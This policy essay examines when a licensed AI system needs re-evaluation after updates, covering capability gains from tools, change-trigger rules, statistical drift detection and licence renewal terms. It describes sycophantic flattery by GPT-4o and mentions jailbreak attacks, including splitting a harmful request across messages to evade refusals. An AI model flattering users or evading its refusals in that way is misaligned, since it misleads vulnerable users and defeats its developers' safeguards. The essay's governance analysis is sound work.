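New tools and more computing time can make a system more capable while its weights stay the same. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues examined better prompts, tools, ways of choosing among several answers, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in steps. They also included some kinds of fine-tuning. For each technique, they estimated how much the computing used in the original training would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. For most techniques the increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

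If a technique improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. California's threshold lies between the two. These estimates may be too high for everyday use, because inventors usually report benchmarks on which their technique works well, and two techniques that fix the same weakness will not give twice the benefit.

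Two experiments from 2024 show the effect more directly. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for searching files, editing them and running programs. It fixed 12.5% of 2,294 real software problems, compared with 1.3% when it was given some relevant files but no tools. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, tested repeated attempts. On a smaller set of similar problems, an open-weight model found a correct solution to 15.9% with one attempt at each problem, and to 56% with 250.

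Those older models scored much lower than current ones do without the tools, so the same tools would not multiply current models' results by ten. The experiments are still relevant to hacking because an attacker can let a system try hundreds of times and needs only one attempt to work. If Assistant A's developer tested it with five minutes and one attempt per task, and later sold a version that works for an hour and retries after each failure, the original hacking score would no longer be a good guide to what customers could do with it.

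Memory creates a different problem, because its effects can build up over many conversations. OpenAI noticed that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly. A test that starts each conversation from scratch could not detect this kind of buildup. After adding memory, the developer would have to test the system with some simulated users over weeks of conversations.

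### Safeguards, users and the world

Filters can affect a safety result as much as the model does. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic attacked a version of Claude with 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get round its refusals. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without extra filters and 4.4% of the time with them. Developers have good reasons to adjust filters, which also block harmless requests and cost money to run. But Assistant A's failure rate would rise from 2% to 20% if a filter that blocks nine in ten of its harmful answers stopped working.

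People may start using a system differently even if the developer does not change it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is a minor annoyance to someone working on a spreadsheet can be dangerous to someone asking whether to leave their family or stop treatment. The developer can detect such a change only by monitoring what people use the system for.

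An evaluation can also go out of date when the world changes but the system stays the same. Wong and colleagues (2021) studied software that warned staff at 24 American hospitals about possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The hospitals were treating sicker people with a new disease, which the software's designers could not have tested for. The extra alerts could have come from more sepsis, more false alarms, or both, so the hospitals could no longer be sure what an alert meant.

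González and colleagues describe a slower version of the same problem in radiology. New scanners, different patients and changes in disease gradually make medical images less like those a model learned from, which reduces its accuracy. For a general-purpose assistant, the most important changes outside the system may be newly discovered software flaws, tricks for avoiding refusals, and other AI tools that criminals can combine with the assistant. A developer that hasn't changed its system has no update to report, which is one argument for licences that expire.

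### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example from aviation of a change that made an approved safety assessment inaccurate. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down automatically in certain high-speed manoeuvres. In the original safety assessment, the software could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing decided that it also needed MCAS at low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed one of the two conditions for activating MCAS, so a false reading from a single sensor could now trigger it.

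The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA any certification documents describing the increase. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key engineers responsible for certification told the inspector general they did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

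A new assessment might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault within seconds, and reviewers who accepted that assumption could have approved the stronger version too. But engineers who did not know about the change could not question it. A similar change to an AI system could be just as easy to overlook. Suppose Assistant A can buy things for its users, and the developer raises the amount it can spend without confirmation from $50 to $5,000. Its weights, tools and filters stay the same, and it makes mistakes as often as before, but each mistake can now cost 100 times as much.

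### The cost of delaying a fix

Requiring developers to repeat every test before every change would delay harmless updates and those that make a system safer. When OpenAI realised that GPT-4o was flattering users, it changed the system instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A 30-day review of the new instructions would have left the faulty version in use for a month or forced OpenAI to shut it down.

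Suppose an update to Assistant A causes 500 extra harmful answers a day, and the developer has a fix that it can test in one day. Waiting 30 days for approval would allow about 14,500 more harmful answers than releasing the fix after the one-day test. If the fix had a 5% chance of causing a worse fault that produced 5,000 harmful answers a day for three days before anyone noticed, that risk would add an expected 750 harmful answers, so the quick release would clearly be better. Waiting for the full 30-day review would be better if the fix could expose a catastrophic ability, for example by weakening the filter that blocks requests about biological weapons.

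Medical AI shows what can happen when approval of updates is slow. Until recently, makers of medical AI in the United States and the European Union needed a new approval for regular updates. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only seven of the 35 European approval bodies in one survey offered an audit within a year. They blame the delay and expense for keeping obsolete systems in use. They also cite a study in which only 2% of AI devices approved by the FDA reported an update with new data. Some of the other 98% may not have needed an update yet, since many products had been on the market for only a few years.

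Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than releasing a new fix, because the developer has already tested the earlier version and seen how people use it. But that version may lack a recent security fix or be open to an attack that criminals have learned since. Before restoring an old version of Assistant A, the developer should at least repeat the tests for any serious faults it has fixed since that version.

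## Setting the rules for re-evaluation after a change

A developer that updates its system every month needs to know in advance which updates count as material changes. Existing laws and proposals rely on five tests. Most of them serve another purpose, such as deciding who must publish a report, but a licensing law could borrow any of them. The table summarises each test and gives an example of a change it could miss.

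| Test | Core of the rule | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | European Commission guideline: the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | A clinic's cheap fine-tuning makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests |
| Capability | Anthropic's proposal: the model is "materially more capable" than any the developer has deployed before | Twelve small improvements in hacking |
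| Safeguards | Anthropic's proposal: the model has "materially weaker safeguards" against a catastrophic risk | A looser filter on questions about self-harm |
| Purpose | EU AI Act: the change alters the system's "intended purpose" | Teenagers start using a general assistant as a counsellor |
| The developer's judgement | California's SB 53: the developer decides when it has substantially modified a model | An update that the developer wrongly considers minor |

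### Computing power

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible when one company fine-tunes another's model. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025. Under these, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the result if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute as a rule of thumb for this test. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects companies to reach that threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

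Assistant A's developer trained it with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a threshold of one third is about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so a clinic's fine-tuning would use under 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 3% of the threshold, even if it greatly weakened the model's refusals. Compressing a model involves almost no training but can also change how it behaves.

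The threshold also depends on what the clinic knows. If it cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original training took, it has to use a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields. That is a twentieth of the true figure for Assistant A, so customers could become providers sooner when a developer discloses less.

None of this applies to Assistant A's own developer, because further training by the original provider never creates a new model under the final guidelines, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports. A preliminary version would have treated a developer's own changes as creating a new model if they used more than about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. That is 0.0015% of Assistant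 A's original training, so almost any serious update would have passed the threshold. In a licensing law, computing power would work best as a backstop that always requires re-evaluation after a very large training run, without treating a small one as evidence that little has changed.

### Capability and safeguards

In December 2025 Anthropic suggested that developers should update their documents "if models are substantially modified". Under its more specific June 2026 framework, a developer would publish a new system card when it gives general access to a model that is materially more capable than any it has deployed before. It would also publish one for a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. Both conditions apply to each of the four catastrophic risks the framework covers. These conditions would be a better trigger for a licence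 than computing power, because they concern what the system can do and how well its safeguards work.

However, the wording works badly for gradual change. Suppose each monthly update raises Assistant A's score on hacking tasks by two percentage points, from 45% at launch to 69% a year later. No version is materially more capable than the one before, so the capability condition may never apply. The safeguard condition requires the developer to compare the new version with earlier ones of similar ability, which can include versions older than the previous one. But by the end of the year the launch version is no longer similar, so the comparison excludes its stricter filters. A licensing law could fix both problems by adding "or than the licensed baseline".

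The EU has a broader rule in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted. A developer that follows the code must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument for acceptable risk. Examples include further training, extra tools, more computing at run time and new uses. They also include better evaluation methods and near misses involving a similar model, so the duty can arise when the developer has changed nothing. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change, although it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

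The problem is that the developer judges whether its own argument still holds. Suppose it lets Assistant A work on a task for an hour instead of five minutes. The code lists extra computing as an example, but only if it materially changes the model, which nobody knows without testing. The code partly addresses this by requiring lighter tests at points the developer sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

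Developers can also write down in advance what would make them reconsider a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release may no longer hold. For Assistant A, these might be a hacking score above 60% or a filter that blocks less than 90% of harmful requests. It is much easier for an inspector to check thresholds like these than to judge whether a change is "material".

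#### A measure of distance

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose a single number for how far a model has moved. Testers score the original and modified versions on four broad abilities, then add up the differences:

*d* = |*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + |*a*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>| + |*a*<sub>3</sub> − *b*<sub>3</sub>| + |*a*<sub>4</sub> − *b*<sub>4</sub>|

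The *a* scores belong to the original and the *b* scores to the modified version. If an update raises one ability from 3.0 to 3.4 and another from 5.0 to 5.2, the distance is 0.6. If the next update adds the same amounts again, the distance from the original is 1.2, which would exceed a limit of 1.0. Comparing each update only with the previous version would miss this, because the distance would be 0.6 both times.

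Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it to policymakers to set the limit. Their measure is less useful for safety than for deciding whether a model is "new". If a version keeps the same four abilities but stops refusing harmful requests, its measured distance from the earlier version is zero. Because the measure is a sum, a gain in a harmless skill also counts as much as a gain in a dangerous one, so a licensing body would need separate limits for the abilities it worries about.

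Another option in the study is to compare answers question by question, since two versions can have the same score but get different questions right. This measure corrects for chance agreement, which is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If two versions agree on 80% of questions, and chance would produce 60%, the adjusted agreement is (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.5. A low figure would be a reason for the developer to look more closely, but it would not show whether the new version is safer.

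### Purpose and use

For high-risk systems, the AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. This test will have little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. The test suits a tool for screening job applicants, whose purpose changes if the company starts using it to decide whom to dismiss. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, which have no intended purpose.

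Even medical products can have purposes so broad that the test becomes less useful. In February 2026 the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, invited experts from industry, medicine and government to a simulation, described in its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. They disagreed about whether a product for "all patients" changes when it reaches a new group under the same tests. They agreed that moving from adults to children would probably be significant, and most thought the same of moving from professionals to the public. The licence for Assistant A could similarly name the main groups of users that the developer tested for. That would not settle what to do if teenagers start asking it for personal advice when the developer has changed nothing.

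China's rules cover some changes of this kind. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a security assessment for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under rules from 2018, such a service needs a new assessment when it adds a relevant function, or when new technology or a large increase in users greatly changes its influence. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee also told providers to repeat their own assessments after "important" model updates. The focus on public opinion reflects the state's interest in controlling information, and a safety licence need not serve that purpose. But growth in users is still a sensible trigger for re-evaluation, because a fault that reaches ten times as many people can do ten times as much harm.

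### The developer's own judgement

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model, but does not define "substantially modified". A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million, must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. It can change that explanation if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to state their definition.

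This flexibility lets the definition change as the technology does, and the developer usually knows most about the change. But two companies could treat the same update differently, and a developer can misjudge its own work, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. In a licensing scheme, the developer would also save money each time it decided that an update didn't need evaluation.

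The bills before Congress make it more urgent to define a release. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer of Assistant A would need 12 permissions a year if every monthly update counted as a release, but might need only one if the term covered only new models. The same definition would determine how often government evaluators had to return under the SAFE AI Act.

A licensing body should use more than one of the five tests. It could require re-evaluation when a change meets any of several written conditions, let the developer classify each change first, and check a sample of those classifications.

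### Pre-authorised change plans

Regulators can also approve some changes before anyone makes them. The AI Act allows for this by excluding changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start from its definition of substantial modification. The FDA has the most developed procedure. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve change plans for medical devices, and the agency published final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. The procedure has five steps:

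1. The manufacturer lists each planned change precisely enough to test it. The maker of a skin cancer tool might plan to retrain it on new images or make it work with another camera. The intended use has to stay the same.
2. The manufacturer writes a protocol, which covers where new data will come from, how it will retrain the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update and inform users.
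3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. After approval, the manufacturer makes a change and runs the promised tests. If the new version passes, it can go on sale without another application. If it fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

Changes to the plan itself generally need a new review. American law also limits gradual drift. A company often gets a new device approved by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes were made under the plan.

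#### The Airlock simulation

British law does not yet formally provide for change plans, although the MHRA supports them. Participants in its simulation discussed how such plans might work for three products: the NHS tool that summarises hospital records, the DeepX skin cancer tool, and Eye2Gene, which uses eye scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye disease. They also tried out a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change alters the product's purpose, how it affects the software, and how much regulatory attention it needs. Because the experts discussed plans rather than testing a working one, the simulation is better evidence of where the problems are than of whether plans are safe.

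The NHS tool was the closest of the three to Assistant A because it uses a large language model. Participants thought a plan could probably cover small changes to the tool's instructions or workflow, but usually not a switch to a different version of the underlying model. They placed adding trusted documents for the model to consult somewhere in between, since this would probably improve the tool but would still need testing.

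They also found that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. Moving a decimal point on a screen takes a programmer a minute but could lead a doctor to misread a dose. The same software could also become riskier if people supervised it less. The participants therefore wanted plans to exclude any change whose effects the manufacturer could not monitor. They wanted each plan to specify when the manufacturer would return to an earlier version, how it would retire old versions and how it would tell users. Returning to an earlier version can be difficult if a hospital has reorganised its staff and computer systems around the new one.

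Eye2Gene's developers expect to add newly discovered genes, and participants could not agree whether this would change the product's intended use. A fixed set of test cases would also become less relevant as the product expanded, but replacing them would alter the standard that the regulator had approved.

#### Whether plans can work for general-purpose systems

A change plan depends on predicting what a change will do. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning might alter a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. The GPT-4o update supports their caution, since each of its parts had looked beneficial on its own.

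A plan can still be useful if it sets the tests and limits instead of promising a particular result. For Assistant A, the plan might allow the developer to reword instructions, tighten filters and train on recent data, as long as total training since the baseline stays below 1% of the original training and the new version passes an agreed set of tests. It would exclude new tools that act outside the conversation, weaker filters against catastrophic misuse, and a new underlying model. Because Assistant A has no intended purpose, the plan would instead set a maximum for dangerous abilities and a minimum for safeguards.

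That would cover many routine updates, but not the ones that make a frontier system most valuable, because these often add abilities that nobody has measured before. The licensing body could also withdraw the plan if updates that passed the agreed tests kept causing faults in use.

### A tiered procedure for Assistant A

The developer of Assistant A should record every change, but most changes need much less than a full evaluation. The table shows one way to decide how much evaluation each type of change needs.

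| What the developer does | Examples of changes | When it may release |
|---|---|---|
| Records the change | Faster software that gives identical answers | Immediately |
| Runs a fixed test set | Reworded instructions; the monthly training update | When the new version passes |
| Evaluates the affected parts | A tool for running programs; a looser filter; a new language | After the licensing body has had ten days to object |
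| Evaluates everything | A new underlying model; a very large training run | When the licensing body approves |

The record should include the date, the reason, the person who approved the change, and enough detail to restore the old version. It should also include changes that seem harmless. Pacchiardi and colleagues list some that cannot substantially affect behaviour, such as storing the weights in another format or running the model on different chips, provided the output stays the same. The developer can confirm this by switching off random variation, sending several hundred requests to both versions, and comparing the answers.

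The fixed test set should be broad enough to catch effects outside the part that changed. It could contain 20 tests, including the 2,000 harmful requests, hacking tasks, tests in several languages and a test for flattery. A few experienced staff should also spend a day looking for problems that the tests do not cover. If the new version fails a test, the developer evaluates the related parts more thoroughly. If this further evaluation shows an ability well beyond the licensed baseline, the developer evaluates everything.

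Suppose the developer adds a tool that lets Assistant A run programs. The developer repeats the hacking evaluation with the tool switched on, tries to make the system misuse the tool, and checks that the monitoring records what the programs do. It can reuse its earlier biology results if it explains why the tool doesn't add to the system's abilities in biology, though a tool that can run scientific software might well do so.

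This approach saves much work. If the licensing body spent 30 days evaluating every monthly update, Assistant A would need 360 review-days a year, and 30 similar systems would need about 30 teams. With one full evaluation of 30 days and six partial ones of five days each year, each system would need 60 review-days, and about five teams could handle all 30 systems.

The saving depends on the developer classifying changes honestly and competently. Suppose the developer records 100 minor changes in a year, and five of them should have had a fuller evaluation. If officials check ten at random, they have only about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. They would do better to choose some entries deliberately, such as changes made shortly before a rise in harmful answers.

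#### Emergency fixes

A developer needs to be able to repair a dangerous fault before re-evaluation is complete. Under an emergency rule, it could release a fix after running the most relevant tests, tell the licensing body within 24 hours, run the fixed test set within two days, and submit the remaining evidence within 30 days. If it missed the 30-day deadline, it would have to withdraw the fix or limit the system. American drug law provides a precedent by letting a manufacturer strengthen a safety warning once the FDA has received the change, without waiting for approval.

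The rule should cover only changes that reduce risk, such as tightening a filter, switching off a tool or restoring an earlier version. Otherwise a developer could call a new feature urgent. Some repairs are hard to classify. For example, a security patch for the tool that runs programs may also change which programs it can run. Participants in the Airlock simulation wanted clearer guidance on when such patches become significant.

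The EU code's rule on updates has no separate emergency procedure. A repair that only makes a model safer probably does not need one, because it does not undermine the argument that the model's risk is acceptable. The code also allows a developer acting in good faith to deliver its updated report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay. This extension does not apply to the risk assessment behind the report.

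### Telling a real change from chance

When the fixed test set gives different results for two versions, the developer has to decide whether the difference is real. The number of requests it needs for each version is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two failure rates. The figure 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 requests per version. Telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

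Sending the same requests to both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version gives 40 harmful answers in 2,000 and the new one gives 60. With separate sets of requests, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. With the same requests, the developer can see which answers changed. If 25 became harmful and only five became safe, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 0.1% of the time. The licensing body should keep some of the requests secret and replace a share each year, so that the developer cannot train the system to pass them. The developer would also run the new requests on a saved copy of the baseline to preserve the comparison and avoid the problem that Eye2Gene faced.

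Even if the old and new versions each give 40 harmful answers to separate sets of 2,000 requests, the true rate of harmful answers could have risen by up to about 0.9 percentage points. The developer should therefore report the largest increase consistent with its results, and the licence should set the largest increase that is acceptable.

#### Small increases that add up

Suppose each of twelve monthly updates raises Assistant A's failure rate by a tenth. The first update raises it from 2% to 2.2%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 81,000 requests per version. After the twelfth update, the rate is 2% × 1.1<sup>12</sup>, or 6.3%. The next table shows the chance of detecting the rise with 2,000 separate requests for each version. The baseline result is 40 failures, so 60 or more failures in a later version would be a significant increase.

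| Update | True failure rate | Chance of detecting a rise since the previous version | Chance of detecting a rise since the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2.7% | 7% | 19% |
| Sixth | 3.5% | 8% | 92% |
| Ninth | 4.7% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Twelfth | 6.3% | 12% | Almost 100% |

The developer should compare the changed system with both the baseline and the previous version. The first comparison shows how far the system has drifted since the licensing body approved it, and the second helps to find the cause of a sudden fault. When a full evaluation leads to a new baseline, the licensing body should keep the original limits. Otherwise, accepting a 50% increase at each of three re-evaluations would raise the failure rate from 2% to 6.75%.

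#### False alarms

More tests also produce more false alarms. If the developer runs 20 tests on each of twelve updates a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a difference, it can expect about twelve false alarms, roughly half of which will look like improvements. If the tests are independent, a harmless update has about a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. If every alarm led to a full evaluation, the developer would have a reason to run fewer tests.

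It could instead require stronger evidence from each test. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% would cut expected false alarms to 0.6 a year, but telling 2% from 4% would then take about 2,170 requests per version. Repeating only the tests that raise an alarm, with new requests, would also reduce false alarms to about 0.6 a year and take far fewer requests. However, if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real problem, the chance that both detect it is only 64%. For catastrophic misuse, the developer should investigate the first alarm without waiting for a repeat.

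### Splitting a change to avoid the rules

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. A customer could avoid the Commission's one-third guideline by fine-tuning Assistant A four times, using 10% of the original training compute each time. No single run would reach a third, but together they would use 40%. A licence should require counting all the compute used for changes since the baseline, including changes by companies under common ownership. California already counts later fine-tuning along with the original training when deciding whether a model has crossed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

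Developers can split other kinds of changes too. They could loosen a filter in five small steps, or release a powerful tool to 5% of users each month and call it an experiment. Anthropic's proposed trigger applies to "general access", so a regulator using that wording would have to decide how many users count as general access. A limit on the total number of users who can try an unevaluated change would be clearer.

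Some developers make small changes for reasons other than avoiding the rules. Small updates are easier to test and reverse, and if something goes wrong, the developer has fewer possible causes to check. Charging a fee or requiring a long form for each update would encourage developers to save up changes and release them together. Measuring the total distance from the baseline avoids this problem because developers gain nothing by splitting or combining changes.

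### When a customer or supplier makes the change

The company that changes a system often does not hold the licence. Suppose a clinic uses the developer's website to fine-tune its own copy of Assistant A on medical consultations, and the copy then refuses far fewer harmful requests. Under the EU guideline, the clinic has used too little computing power to count as its provider. The developer is still responsible for the original model, but it did not choose the clinic's training data and may not know how the copy behaves.

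According to Orrick, even a customer that passes the threshold has duties only for its modification. That is fair to a company that did not build the original model, but a clinic that tested only medical answers could miss the wider effects of its fine-tuning. The AI Act gives more responsibility to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system. That company becomes the system's provider, and the original provider's main remaining duty is to cooperate.

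For hosted systems like the clinic's copy, the licensed developer is best placed to run the tests. Its licence could cover customers' versions if the developer ran the fixed test set on each one before switching it on. With 500 customers and 2,000 harmful requests per version, there would be a million answers, which an automated grader could check. If fine-tuning had left every version at a 2% failure rate, about one of the 500 would reach the limit of 60 harmful answers by chance. The clinic would have to state its intended use and test the system's medical accuracy, because it knows the patients. If the clinic wanted to switch off safeguards that the licence required, it would need its own licence.

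Customers can also change a system without training it. The licensed developer could let them write their own instructions within limits it has tested, but a customer who connects Assistant A to hospital equipment creates a use the developer may never have considered. The contract should require the customer to report such a connection before making it, and the licence should make the customer responsible if it does not.

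Many companies sell products built on another company's model, and the Airlock participants worried that the supplier might change that model without the product's maker noticing. These companies should buy access to a fixed version of the model and get at least 30 days' notice before the supplier withdraws it. They should treat a supplier's update as a change to their own system and test it. To detect unannounced changes, they could send the same few hundred requests every day and look for a sudden shift in the answers.

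A supplier may refuse to reveal what it has changed because the details are valuable to competitors. It could instead give them to the licensing body in confidence, and the body could tell the product's maker which tests to repeat. If the supplier's model has its own licence, the product's maker could also rely on the supplier's evaluation of the model's general abilities and test only the effects of the instructions, tools and filters it has added. With open-weight models there may be no supplier to ask, so a company that modifies one and offers it to the public would have to do all the testing itself.

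## Setting the licence term and carrying out renewal

A developer must return to the licensing body when it makes a material change to its system, and also when its licence expires, even if it has no change to report.

### What an expiry date adds

Suppose Assistant A's licence allows a failure rate of up to 3%. After a year, the current version gives 44 harmful answers to 2,000 requests of the original kind (2.2%), and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below 3%, so it passes. But attackers have learned to get round refusals by splitting a request across several messages. When testers do the same in 2,000 new requests, the current version gives 110 harmful answers (5.5%) and a saved copy of the launch version gives 108. The system has hardly changed, so comparing it with the launch version reveals no problem, but a renewal test that includes the new attack shows that it no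 longer meets the 3% limit.

When evaluators develop better tests or the licensing body raises its standards, renewal lets officials apply them to systems already on sale. Without an expiry date, an old system could stay on sale even if it didn't meet the standards required of new competitors. Renewal can also expose unreported changes, because officials can compare the version in use with the last one in the developer's records.

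A licensing body with the power to re-examine any system at any time could do all this without an expiry date, but it would have to choose its targets and prove its case. American chemicals law shows how hard proving a case can be. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. The agency spent ten years on its case against asbestos and banned most products containing it in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not justified it adequately. Under a renewable licence, the manufacturers would have had to supply the evidence.

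If a fault appears at a random point in a one-year licence, the renewal tests will be six months away on average, so monitoring still has to catch anything urgent.

### The costs of renewal

Renewal takes staff time from the developer and the licensing body even when nothing is wrong. It also makes customers less certain that they can keep using the system. A hospital might spend six months connecting Assistant A to its records and training its staff, and would hesitate to start if the licence had only a year left. The licensing body can reduce this problem by deciding well before the expiry date, but it cannot guarantee renewal.

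Reviewers may also come to approve renewals routinely. In 2007 the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that some staff reports on reactor renewals repeated parts of the company's application almost word for word, so readers could not tell what the staff had checked for themselves. An AI licensing body could look for the same problem by giving a few randomly chosen renewals a full evaluation. This is a better check than the approval rate, which may be high because developers fix faults before they apply. If three of 30 systems had a serious hidden fault, a random sample of six would have about a 50% chance of including at least one of them. If full evaluations kept finding faults that ordinary reviews had missed, the ordinary reviews would be too light.

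### Licence terms in other fields

| Permission | First term | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act certificate for AI in regulated products | Up to 5 years | Up to 5 years at a time |
| EU AI Act certificate for sensitive uses | Up to 4 years | Up to 4 years at a time |
| EU medicine, ordinary authorisation | 5 years | Usually unlimited after one renewal |
| EU medicine, conditional authorisation | 1 year | 1 year at a time |
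| EU pesticide ingredient | Usually up to 10 years | Up to 15 years |
| US nuclear reactor | Up to 40 years | Up to 20 years at a time |

These terms are a weak guide to how quickly an AI evaluation goes out of date. The 40-year limit on American reactor licences, for example, came from economic and antitrust concerns rather than an estimate of how long a reactor stays safe.

#### Certificates under the EU AI Act

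The nearest equivalent in AI law is the certificate that notified bodies, which are assessment organisations approved by EU governments, will issue for some high-risk systems. A notified body can extend a certificate only after reassessing the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. Most developers of AI for sensitive uses will assess their own products and need no certificate, with biometric systems the main exception. The rules on high-risk systems have been postponed, so nobody yet knows how well these renewals will work.

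During the term, the provider tells the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, under the Act's procedure reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VII Conformity based on an assessment of the quality management system*. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. A supplement expires with its certificate, so approving a change in the third year of a four-year certificate doesn't postpone the expiry date.

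A deployment licence needs the same rule. Otherwise, each approved update to Assistant A could restart the one-year term, and the licence might never expire. A full evaluation during the year could reasonably restart the term if the developer submitted everything a renewal requires.

The EU procedure's limits on access to the model would suit Assistant A less well. The notified body can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate, but it can examine the trained model only after all other reasonable methods have failed. A body that renews frontier licences would need direct access to the model from the start, because it has to check which version people are using and look for abilities the developer may have missed.

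#### Medicines

The EU's ordinary authorisation for a medicine initially lasts five years. To renew it, the company submits an updated file, and regulators weigh the medicine's benefits and risks again. After that renewal, the authorisation normally has no end date. In 2023 the European Commission proposed to drop the renewal for most new medicines and keep a five-year limit only where a safety concern justified it. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the wider reform in December 2025.

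The reform is evidence against expiry where a product stays the same and its maker already reports on its safety. An authorised drug keeps the same molecule, and companies generally have to submit safety reports every six months for a medicine's first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. The case for dropping renewal is much weaker for Assistant A, because it is updated monthly and people are looking for ways to misuse it.

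The EU's conditional authorisations for medicines are a closer match. They allow a medicine that meets an urgent need onto the market before the company has complete evidence, and they expire after one year unless renewed. Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received one in 2014. In September 2023, after a further trial had failed to confirm that the drug worked, the EU's medicines agency recommended against renewal. The company contested the advice, and the Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025. Regulators can therefore use annual renewal to remove a product if the company never produces the promised evidence, but opposition from the company and worried patients can make the process take much longer than a year.

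### Periodic reports instead of expiry

No bill before Congress is known to set an expiry date for permission to offer an AI system. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but it is not known to make that approval expire. When the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act, it described safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers but did not mention renewal. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, FRONTIER would require a developer to publish a new report when it deployed a new or substantially modified model.

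An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Congress would therefore have to reconsider the law, but a developer whose model had passed would not have to submit it again by any particular date.

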